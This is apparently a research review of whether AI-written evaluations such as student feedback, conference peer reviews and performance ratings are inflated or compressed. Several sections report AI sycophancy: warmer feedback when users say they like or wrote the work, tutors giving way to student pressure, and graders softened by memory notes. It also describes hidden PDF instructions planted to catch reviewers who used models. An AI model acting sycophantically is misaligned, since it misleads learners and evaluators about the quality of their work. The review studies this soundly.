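Students described as low achievers instead got short comments full of corrections, while supposed high achievers read that the same essays were "compelling". The models exaggerated the difference between the two groups rather than hiding it, so this is not compression. The result also suggests that a teacher who mentions a student's poor record will get a harsher reading of an essay that may be good.

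The method identifies distinctive words, so it doesn't show how much more praise one group received. Names associated with particular groups had much smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions, so teachers could avoid most of the problem by leaving the descriptions out. Even without a name, the essay itself may contain clues. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports that changing words such as "he" to "she" inside an essay changed the comments, and that essays that seemed to be by girls or women received more commands while the others received more suggestions.

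### When students plead or object

Students often ask a model about their own work, and its feedback can be skewed toward pleasing them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated Sharma and colleagues' feedback test with GPT-5.4-mini. Excluding ties, its feedback was warmer in 94.7% of comparisons when the user added "I really like" the work, 79.5% when the user claimed to have written it, and only 2.2% when the user said they disliked it. Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced the first two figures to about 65%, where 50% would mean no effect.

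Students can also influence whether a model recognizes a wrong answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when a student suggested an incorrect answer, though more capable models were less susceptible. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes a test in which a simulated student states a misconception, hears the tutor's reply and then applies pressure, for example by appealing to an authority or to the tutor's sympathy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way in about 14% of 4,529 replies. The test framed the misconceptions to sound credible, so models might do better in ordinary lessons. The rate also depends on who judges the replies. When *FIGS* repeated an older test of this kind, it found that the AI judge had wrongly marked some replies as giving way.

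A plea for kindness can affect how an AI grades work in a later conversation. In *The Memory Trap*, Claude Opus 4.7 missed errors in 22% of incorrect maths solutions when its memory held notes from such pleas, up from 16%. Its grades for flawed olympiad proofs rose by about 0.18 of a step on a four-step scale, but only two of the five models became significantly more generous on these proofs. Complaints about soft feedback had a much larger effect. With notes from users who had asked for rigour, Claude Sonnet 5 alleged flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments, whereas no model did so in more than 4% without the notes.

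No study seems to have directly tested what happens when a student names the grade they expect. The closest is *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which told models that an earlier judge had given the work a certain score and concluded that such scores compromise the new judgement. Those scores were random and always below 4 out of 5, whereas a hopeful student would name a high grade. The model might also reasonably trust a student less than a previous judge.

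The outcomes of real appeals are hard to interpret. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports 185 appeals from about 850 AI-assisted evaluations. Models helped review the appeals, and 137 appeals led to a changed grade. The original marking may have been poor, or the models may have been too easy to persuade. Submitting some appeals with no merit would help distinguish between these explanations.

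### What undeserved praise costs a learner

A student who is told that a weak paragraph is strong will probably leave it alone and miss the chance to improve it. Unfair criticism wastes time, but it gives the student a reason to check or complain. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced both kinds of error into an automatic marker. Marking wrong answers as correct harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake when their answers were marked right.

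People usually defend generous comments by saying that encouragement keeps students working. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which AI feedback increased secondary students' revision, motivation and positive emotions. That is a good reason to give students feedback, but it doesn't show that the praise has to be undeserved. People interviewed for *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) believed that positive comments reinforce good habits, and the tool in that study praised particular achievements alongside its criticism to avoid sycophancy. According to the tutor-training principles in *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025), praise should be sincere, earned and specific, and a repeated "great job" loses its meaning. Praise can also lower students' motivation and confidence in their abilities,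 mainly when teachers praise personal traits instead of effort, according to research cited in the study of 35 pieces of feedback.

Naveed and Fain tested how flattering feedback affects revision by having 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and revise. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used a mildly sycophantic one. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. But short emails leave little room for a serious flaw, so the experiment may understate how much flattery would hurt someone writing an essay.

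Blunt feedback can also put people off. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions and found the accuracy-first one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A student who feels insulted may stop asking for comments and so get no benefit from accurate criticism. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If it was the wording, a model could be just as honest without putting off as many students.

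### Are models more generous than careful markers?

For marks, the first premise is wrong more often than right, since most models in the largest comparisons were stricter than trained humans. A teacher who asks for a mark without offering an opinion is like the neutral committee described earlier, so a general habit of kindness should have made the marks too high. The premise holds better for weak work on some assignments, where models raise the mark much as GPT-5-mini did for weak job applications.

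Models give warmer comments when students say that they wrote or like the work, which supports sycophancy as a cause. A teacher asking about someone else's essay doesn't give the model that cue, and there is little evidence on whether the model's comments would then be kinder than a careful teacher's. So a school that has checked a model's marks still can't assume that the model's comments are equally strict.

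## Peer reviews written entirely by a model

A model reviewing a research paper, like one marking an essay, can read all of the work it is judging. Most models marked essays more strictly than trained humans did. When reviewing research papers, though, some models are strict and others would accept nearly everything.

Nobody edited the model's scores or wording in the studies below, so these reviews are better evidence about the model itself than reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

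### How researchers run the test

ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviews Wen studied, publishes the reviews and scores of both accepted and rejected papers. A researcher can therefore give a model a submission, the conference's reviewer guidelines and the review form, and compare its score with those of the three or four humans who reviewed the same paper. The request usually contains no hint of what anyone thinks of the paper, so, as with the neutral committee, a generous score is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user.

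A higher average than the humans' indicates level inflation, and a smaller gap between accepted and rejected papers suggests compression.

Human scores are an imperfect standard. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same 882 submissions independently. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026). Using acceptance decisions as the standard also favors the human reviewers, because the conference saw their scores when it made those decisions.

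Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that the public PDF of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final version, revised after review, while the PDF of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. A model that gets these files compares improved papers with unimproved ones, which should make it look better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones than it is.

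### A 6 or a 7 for almost everything

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The prompt contained the conference's guidelines and did not ask the model to be lenient or harsh. Almost all of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 6 and 7 out of 10, whether the paper was good or bad.

The researchers used one human review to estimate each paper's quality, then compared GPT-4o's scores with those of the other human reviewers. As in Sunkavalli's comparison of essay marks, this keeps chance variation in the human scores from being mistaken for compression. The other reviewers' scores still rose with the paper's quality, but GPT-4o's hardly did.

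On papers that showed little sign of AI writing, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' ratings. In a sample of only accepted papers, the gap was 0.7. Compressing scores into a narrow range would by itself shrink the gap in this way. If a reviewer gave every paper a 6.5, a paper that humans rate 3.5 would gain three points, one they rate 6.5 would gain nothing, and one they rate 8 would lose 1.5. Whether that reviewer looked generous, accurate or harsh would depend on which papers were in the sample.

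GPT-4o's ratings seemed especially generous for papers written with AI help, averaging 2.2 points higher than human reviewers' ratings. This extra generosity disappeared among accepted papers. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o rated weak papers generously in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar pattern when GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's ratings averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. It rated ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than the humans had, and those with a human average of 7.5 about 0.3 points lower. Luck in the human scores explains some of this difference, since the researchers sorted the papers by the same scores they compared the model with. But luck should cancel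 out across the whole sample, so it can't explain why the model's overall average was more than a point above the human average.

Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini's scores would have made 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers acceptable. This figure partly reflects a low pass mark of 5. The researchers chose it so that at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters would clear it on their human scores, and plenty of rejected papers probably did too. GPT-5-mini still looks lenient with a stricter cutoff of 6. It gave a 5 or lower to about 18% of the 991 ICLR papers, or roughly 180. Even if all of those were rejected papers, more than 300 of the 500 rejected papers must have received a 6 or higher.

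### Original submissions, with GPT-5, Llama and Qwen

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) avoided revised files by collecting 50 ICLR 2026 submissions before the final versions replaced them. GPT-5 and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, reviewed each submission.

| Reviewer | All papers | Accepted (21) | Rejected (29) | Difference | Correlation with human scores |
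|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

All three models scored papers much higher than the human reviewers did. Llama and Qwen gave nearly every paper an 8, so their scores barely distinguish the papers the conference accepted from those it rejected. GPT-5 scored accepted papers about 2.1 points higher than the humans did and rejected papers about 2.8 points higher, but it still ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the humans.

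An editor could stretch GPT-5's scores over a wider range, but this would not fully restore the difference between accepted and rejected papers. The average human scores for the two groups were about 1.5 standard deviations apart, while GPT-5's were about 0.9 apart, so its scores for the two groups overlapped more than the human scores did, even after allowing for their narrower range. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 papers. The clear difference between GPT-5 and the two open models is more reliable than the exact size of GPT-5's shortfall relative to human reviewers.

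GPT-5 gave papers high scores despite criticizing them at length. Its reviews averaged about 3,400 words, versus about 450 for human reviews, and made a median of 36 separate points, versus 11. They covered 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns and 12% of their minor ones. When Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for the number of weaknesses listed, GPT-5 did about as well as an individual human at finding the problems other humans had found. Wen found that human reviewers were polite about papers they scored badly, whereas GPT-5 wrote pages of objections to papers it recommended. A review's score can therefore be inflated even when its text is not.

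### Taking the authors' word for it

A research paper is its authors' case for publication, much as a personal statement is an applicant's case for admission. A model that knows only the paper may accept that case too readily. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models were 4.5 times more likely than humans to repeat limitations a paper's authors had already admitted, instead of finding new ones.

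Alharbi tested this more directly by planting 145 errors in 55 ICLR papers. Some of the errors were numbers in the abstract changed to contradict the results, and others were reversed conclusions. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors. With a prompt to cross-check the paper's claims, they detected 22.2%.

When they worked from the text alone, these two models also gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to papers that humans had averaged at 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. One would expect this of a reviewer that misses most contradictions, since it has few reasons to mark a flawed paper down. About half of these text-only reviews also embellished, describing figures the model had never received. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model would probably catch more errors. Alharbi also did not test how many of these errors human reviewers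 would have caught.

Scores can depend on how a paper is written as well as on its findings. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in more confident and more hesitant language, and was told to leave the claims and results unchanged. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident version more often than the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of the papers, and only the hesitant version for 2.8%.

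Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hesitation. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. This is a form of uneven inflation, because a careful author who writes "may" and "suggests" could score lower than one who is equally uncertain but doesn't say so.

### Models that are as strict as humans

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-5, two of which did not generally give generous scores. It used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics. Of these, 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted as posters, as most accepted papers are, and 100 were among the few selected for talks, known as orals. Reviewers could give a 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The table shows median scores.

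| Decision | Humans | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Claude's and GPT-5.4's scores did not differ significantly from the humans' for rejected papers and posters, but both models were stricter on orals. Gemini was more generous than the humans in all three groups and gave an 8 ("accept, good paper") to 16 of the 100 rejected papers.

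Li and colleagues found a similar divide when they gave 12 models the same instructions for reviewing 898 papers. Most models gave higher scores than the human reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B's scores were between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4's scores were about half a point lower than the humans' at both ICLR conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini's were lower at all three conferences in the study.

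The widest range comes from Leysen and colleagues, who collected ratings of the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions in October and November 2026. Five of the six AI reviewers were language models. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible answer on the form and does not write text. The figures are for ratings without a written review.

| AI reviewer | Average rating, out of 10 | Papers rated "weak accept" or higher |
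|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

The conference was still reviewing these papers, so there were no final human scores to compare with. But ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would accept 99%, is far too generous, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which would accept 7%, is too harsh. If the conference switched from Gemini to Haiku, an author could go from near-certain acceptance to near-certain rejection.

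The company that made a model does not reliably predict how generously the model scores papers. The Claude models in these studies are fairly strict, but GPT-5 was very generous on the 50 original submissions, while GPT-5.5 gave the 504 papers in the study of writing style an average of only 3.55. Newer models are not consistently stricter either, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is among the newest and most generous reviewers in the table.

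### The same model as area chair

GPT-4o was much stricter when it acted as an area chair, who reads a paper's reviews and recommends whether to accept it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave it the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers. It accepted 44 of them (19%), while the conference had accepted 107 (47%). The conference had accepted all 44, so GPT-4o's mistake was to reject the other 63 papers that the conference accepted.

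The researchers suggest that GPT-4o takes the labels on the form too literally. The form calls an 8 an "accept", but reviewers usually reserve it for very good papers, and many accepted papers have lower averages. Misunderstanding this could make the model too strict as an area chair, rejecting papers with a mixture of 5s and 6s, and too generous as a reviewer, giving an 8 to any paper that seemed worth accepting.

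The input may also matter. GPT-4o read the authors' account of their work when it was a reviewer, but read other people's criticisms of that work when it was area chair. If it tends to adopt the view expressed in whatever it has just read, it would be kinder as a reviewer than as area chair. Giving the area chair the paper along with the reviews would help to test this, because its acceptance rate should rise if the explanation is right. Both explanations count against the idea that GPT-4o is kind about everything it evaluates.

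### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model explains much of the disagreement, since different models' average ratings of the same papers can differ by more than four points. The instructions explain some of the rest. Telling a model how harsh to be has a much larger effect than ordinary changes in wording, which do little. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried four neutral versions of their prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average score stayed between 4.3 and 4.7.

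Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The share of papers receiving an 8 fell from 50% to 7%, and the average score fell from about 6.8 to 5.8, close to the human average. The instruction nearly removed the level inflation but made the compression worse, because 73% of the papers now received a 6, whereas scores had previously been spread between two values.

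An earlier generation of models behaved the same way in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, by Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues. The models were told to be rigorous and to accept about as many papers as the conference did. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave ICLR papers average scores of 4.4 and 4.5, more than a point below the human average of 5.7. Yet in 15 of 24 tests, which covered three models and eight conferences, the models' scores did not differ significantly between accepted and rejected papers. Each test had only 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers, so it could easily have missed a small difference, but the human scores differed significantly at all eight conferences with the same sample sizes.

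The rating scale affects the results too. The ICLR 2023 form allowed only a 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer who thought a paper deserved a 7 had to give it a 6 or an 8. Different scales also make gaps hard to compare between conferences. On mostly accepted papers, GPT-4o's scores were about 0.7 points higher than humans' at ICLR and about 0.8 points higher at ICML, a third machine-learning conference. But ICML's scale runs only from 1 to 5, so its gap covers 19% of the scale, compared with 8% at ICLR.

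Finally, the choice of papers can make a reviewer who gives a narrow range of scores look kind or harsh, as with the reviewer who always gives 6.5. Fichtl and colleagues drew their papers at random, and most had been rejected. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez deliberately chose orals for a third of their sample, although orals are fewer than 2% of ICLR submissions. Generosity towards weak papers therefore affects the average more in the random sample, and strictness towards excellent papers affects it more in the sample with many orals.

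### Good papers and excellent ones

Generosity therefore varies from model to model, but the loss of fine distinctions affects strict and lenient models alike. In the study of 300 papers, all three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but unlike the human scores, theirs did not separate orals from posters. The models also never used a 0 or a 10.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each gave one rating on a coarse scale, whereas the human figure averaged several ratings. A single human reviewer can't give a 5.33 either, and might have trouble telling an oral from a poster. The conference had seen the human scores when it chose the orals, and another committee might have chosen different ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez accept that their result shows disagreement with the conference and doesn't prove that models can't recognize excellent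 work. Revised files probably don't explain this failure, though, since researchers can improve their papers after acceptance for both orals and posters.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best counterexample. On the 504 ICLR papers, its scores were typically 12% of the scale away from the human reviewers' average, compared with 16.5% for another human's score. But a reviewer who gave every paper an average score would never be very far from the others either. A more demanding test is whether Claude scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. It would do so about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are useful, but a committee that relied on them alone would make many mistakes.

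Models also rank the same papers differently. In the study of 150 submissions, rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Adjusting every model's scores to the same average would therefore not make the models interchangeable, because their scores would still favor different papers.

Giving the model other papers for comparison may help. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a reference paper for each possible score, chosen because all of its human reviewers had agreed on that score. With these references, the model gave 15% of ICLR papers a 5 and 50% an 8. Without them, it gave only 2% a 5 and 66% an 8. The prompt that came with the references also told the model to be critical, so the references may not account for all of the change. But telling the model to be harsh had pushed its scores together, while the references spread them out. The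 same model also rated job applications more accurately when it could compare five at a time. Human reviewers with several submissions can make such comparisons without being told to.

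## Whether the praise survives the person who signs

The argument's second premise is that most people who sign AI-drafted evaluations don't tone down the praise. A reviewer whose AI draft recommends a 7 can still enter a 4 on the conference's form, and a manager can delete "exceptional" from an annual review. If most signers made such changes, inflated drafts would hardly matter.

Peer review again provides the best evidence. Several people review each paper, and when some of them use AI and others don't, researchers can compare their scores for the same paper.

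### Reviews of the same paper

ICLR 2024 was the first ICLR conference whose reviewers could have used ChatGPT. For *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the conference's 28,028 reviews through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. After correcting for its false positives on older reviews, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. On average, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher out of 10 than scores in human reviews of the same paper. The gap was 0.45 points when another human reviewer had given the paper a 1, the lowest possible score.

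Even small differences can affect decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues paired 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had only human reviews and matched on all but one score. For example, they could pair a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

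Sharma, Joachims and Dean found a slightly larger gap in scores. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each review a model had written, and counted the review as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. Across 10,945 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 that had received both kinds of review, the AI-assisted reviews scored the same paper about 0.25 points higher.

Most of that excess was for weak papers. Where another human reviewer had rated the paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For medium and strong papers, the gap was close to zero. AI-assisted reviews therefore compress scores somewhat as well as inflating them slightly. They also agreed with the conference's final decision less often than human reviews did (73.8% versus 77.7%). Where the other human reviewer had rated the paper 5, just below the bar, more than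 nine in ten of these disagreements came from AI-assisted reviews recommending a paper that ICLR rejected.

GPT-4o reviewing ICLR 2025 papers by itself was about 1.6 points more generous on papers with little sign of AI writing. The excess in the reviews that people signed was only about 15% of that. The signers may have removed most of the model's leniency, or many of them may have chosen a score first and only wanted help with the wording, leaving no leniency to remove. Detection software can't distinguish between these cases because it analyzes only the finished text.

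Some reviewers do seem to leave all the writing to a model. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram's software classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-written and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells this software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But it also ran the software on ICLR's 2022 reviews, from before ChatGPT, and reports that the software did not misclassify any fully human review as fully AI-written.

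Emi also found that average scores rose with the amount of AI involvement. This doesn't prove Emi's claim that reviewers must be handing over the judgement as well as the wording. Emi argues that the averages would be equal if reviewers used AI only to rephrase their own opinions, but the averages cover different papers and different reviewers, and people who use AI heavily might give higher scores anyway. A reviewer can also choose the score and have a model write everything else.

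### Who chooses to use AI

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for the paper but not for the reviewer. A reviewer with six papers to finish by Sunday night might skim each one, notice few faults, settle on a safe score of 6, and ask a model to write the review. Their scores for weak papers would be too high and their reviews would look AI-assisted, but hurry would have caused both the high scores and the use of AI.

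Lenient reviewers could produce the same pattern if they are also more likely to use AI, for instance because people who take reviewing less seriously are both kinder and more willing to use it. Separating this explanation from an effect of AI requires randomly assigning who may use it, not just collecting more reviews.

### The experiment at ICML 2026

The organizers of ICML 2026 set two policies on the use of language models in peer review. One banned them from every stage of reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish a review, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two randomizations.

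The first concerned 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to reviews under the permissive policy. The organizers moved a random 10% of these papers to the ban. The second concerned reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. The organizers put 1,008 of these reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. The researchers compared the two groups' scores on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

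To check whether the policies changed behaviour, they ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's software.

| | Papers assigned at random | Reviewers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with AI banned, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | |
| Average score with limited AI use allowed | 3.32 | |
| Difference in score | About 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Reviews classed as human-written, AI banned | 58.8% | 48.2% |
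| Reviews classed as human-written, limited AI use allowed | 37.0% | 35.4% |

Scores were almost identical under the two policies, and so were ICML's acceptance rates, at 27.0% for papers reviewed under the AI ban and 26.5% for the others. Reviewers were also about equally confident in their scores, although in a later survey 57% of those who had used AI thought it had made them more confident in their evaluations.

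The text changed a little more than the scores. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated their quality slightly higher. About half of that quality advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and the comparison of randomly assigned reviewers showed no difference in quality. Longer reviews also don't necessarily contain more criticism. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, a study of reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews were longer but gave more of their space to summarizing the paper and less to its originality.

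### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

In the comparison of papers, the policies changed whether AI was involved in only about 22 of every 100 reviews. Most reviewers behaved the same way under either policy, so any effect of AI on scores would be diluted.

A rough calculation, which Kim and colleagues did not make, shows how much this matters. Their published averages, spreads and test statistics imply that scores were about 0.014 points higher under the permissive policy, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.05. If the change in AI use caused the whole difference, the effect on each affected review was:

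0.014 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.06 points

Dividing the interval's endpoints by 0.22 in the same way gives a range from about −0.1 to 0.23, so the experiment is compatible with no effect, but also with AI raising a reviewer's score by about 0.2 on the six-point scale.

That range includes the gap from the earlier ICLR data. ICLR's scale runs from 1 to 10 and ICML's from 1 to 6, so the ICLR gap of 0.25 points corresponds to about 0.14 points at ICML. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its result weakens the case that AI raises the scores people sign, but it doesn't contradict the earlier findings.

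It does make a large effect unlikely. GPT-4o's own excess of 1.6 points at ICLR corresponds to about 0.9 points on ICML's scale, which is several times the top of the range. On average, reviewers who used AI because the policy allowed it did not submit scores that generous.

The calculation depends on the 22-point difference in AI use, which was estimated from a small sample of reviews and could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31 points. If it was 12, the experiment could not rule out an effect of about 0.4 points, which is still well short of 0.9. The comparison of randomly assigned reviewers is much less informative. Its interval was wider and AI use differed by only 13 points, so the same division allows an effect of about half a point in either direction.

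The experiment also shows no clear sign of compression. The standard deviation of the papers' average scores was 0.72 with limited AI use allowed and 0.74 with AI banned, and the overall distributions did not differ significantly. But even strong compression in a fifth of the reviews might barely change these figures.

### What the permissive policy allowed

Reviewers who obeyed the permissive policy formed their own judgement and used AI only to read or rewrite, so they had no generous verdict from a model to pass on. If everyone had followed the rules, the experiment would have shown only that this limited help doesn't raise scores, which tells us little about someone who signs an evaluation that started from a model's verdict.

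Many reviewers broke the rules. In the anonymous survey, 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use of AI. About 24% used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI.

The true figure under the ban is probably higher. Pangram's software classed only about half of the sampled reviews by randomly assigned reviewers under the ban as human-written, and the organizers did not survey the reviewers they had caught breaking it. The organizers caught them by hiding instructions in the PDFs for a model to insert two particular phrases into its response. Of those caught, 398 were also authors at the conference, and the organizers rejected 497 of their papers as a penalty.

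This rule-breaking limits the experiment in a way that a larger sample would not fix. Reviewers who would hand the whole judgement to a model under any policy are in both groups, so their effect on scores cancels out of the comparison. They could cause much of the gap at ICLR without the experiment detecting it. The experiment measures only the effect on reviewers who use AI when the rules allow it and stop when the rules forbid it. These reviewers are probably more conscientious than average.

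Many respondents who broke the rules said an overwhelming number of papers had led them to rely on AI more than they intended. This doesn't prove they scored papers more generously, but it adds support to the suspicion about hurried reviewers.

The models may also have changed. Reviewers for ICLR 2024 and 2025 had access to models of roughly GPT-4o's generation. Some models released by the spring of 2026 scored typical conference papers about as strictly as humans did, so a reviewer using one of them would have had little inflation to pass on. The small difference at ICML might therefore be due to stricter models as much as to careful signers. Nobody recorded which models the reviewers used or what scores those models would have given.

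About 84% of reviewers who used AI said they had read and checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. But the survey was voluntary, so the reviewers who responded were likely to be unusually diligent, and 41% of them had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. One respondent admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

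### Area chairs who disagree with the model

Area chairs offer another test. GPT-4o was harsher than humans in that role, so if area chairs passed on its verdicts, those who used AI should have accepted fewer papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found the opposite. They detected substantial AI use in about 49% of area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025. Across 2024 and 2025, papers with an AI-assisted report had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers in the same field with similar reviewer scores. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%.

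GPT-4o's recommendations matched 69% of the decisions in area chairs' AI-assisted reports and 77% of those in human-written ones. This gap is hard to explain if the chairs who used AI were copying the model's recommendations, although they may have used other models or asked different questions.

The researchers suggest that area chairs may use AI mainly to write acceptances. In an acceptance, they can largely summarize what the reviewers liked, but in a rejection they have to justify the decision to disappointed authors. If so, the decision led to the use of AI. Lenient area chairs might also be more likely to use AI. The same objections apply to the reviewers' scores. An AI-assisted evaluation can be more generous than a human one even when the model on its own would have been stricter.

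### Managers and unwelcome ratings

Signers accept high recommendations more often than low ones. The accounting researchers Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys gave 242 experienced managers a hypothetical employee to evaluate and an algorithm that scored the employee's relationships with customers. The managers could use the algorithm's rating or rely on their own judgement. About 60% used the rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low, BusinessThink reports.

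The managers' reluctance to accept low ratings was linked to worries about damaging their relationship with the employee, and did not seem to come from a belief that the algorithm was wrong. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version of the study, gives the same motive. The supervisors who raised strangers' typing scores when a bonus was at stake had no relationship to protect, so managers who work with the employee may have at least two reasons to be lenient.

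If managers override low ratings more often than high ones, the signed ratings can be inflated even if the model is fair on average. Suppose a model rates 100 employees one point too high and another 100 one point too low. If managers keep 60 of the high ratings and 42 of the low ones, and correct the rest, 60 employees end up overrated and 42 underrated. The model's errors cancel out, but the signed ratings are too high on average. A harsh model would not necessarily produce harsh reviews, since managers are most likely to override its low ratings.

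Managers used a low rating more often, 63% of the time, when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback. Being able to adjust its final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating. The researchers attribute the increase to managers having a better sense of how the algorithm worked. More use doesn't guarantee more accurate ratings, because a manager who can change the weights can also favour whatever the employee did best.

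The managers were reacting to a score for a fictional employee. With a real employee, they would have more reason to avoid conflict, but also more knowledge to help them spot a wrong rating. Text may also be easier to accept than a score, because the manager doesn't have to justify a particular number and nobody is likely to complain about an overgenerous paragraph.

### How much people edit a draft

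In the largest experiment on editing, people changed the AI's draft only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote another paragraph for each person, based on their original paragraph, their bullet points or just a number showing how far they agreed. The participants had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

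Over 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. Even after the writers' edits, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points friendlier on a 100-point scale, 9.6 points more optimistic and 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed more alike, since those whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6. AI-assisted reviews at ICLR showed a similar pattern, with the largest increases at the bottom of the range.

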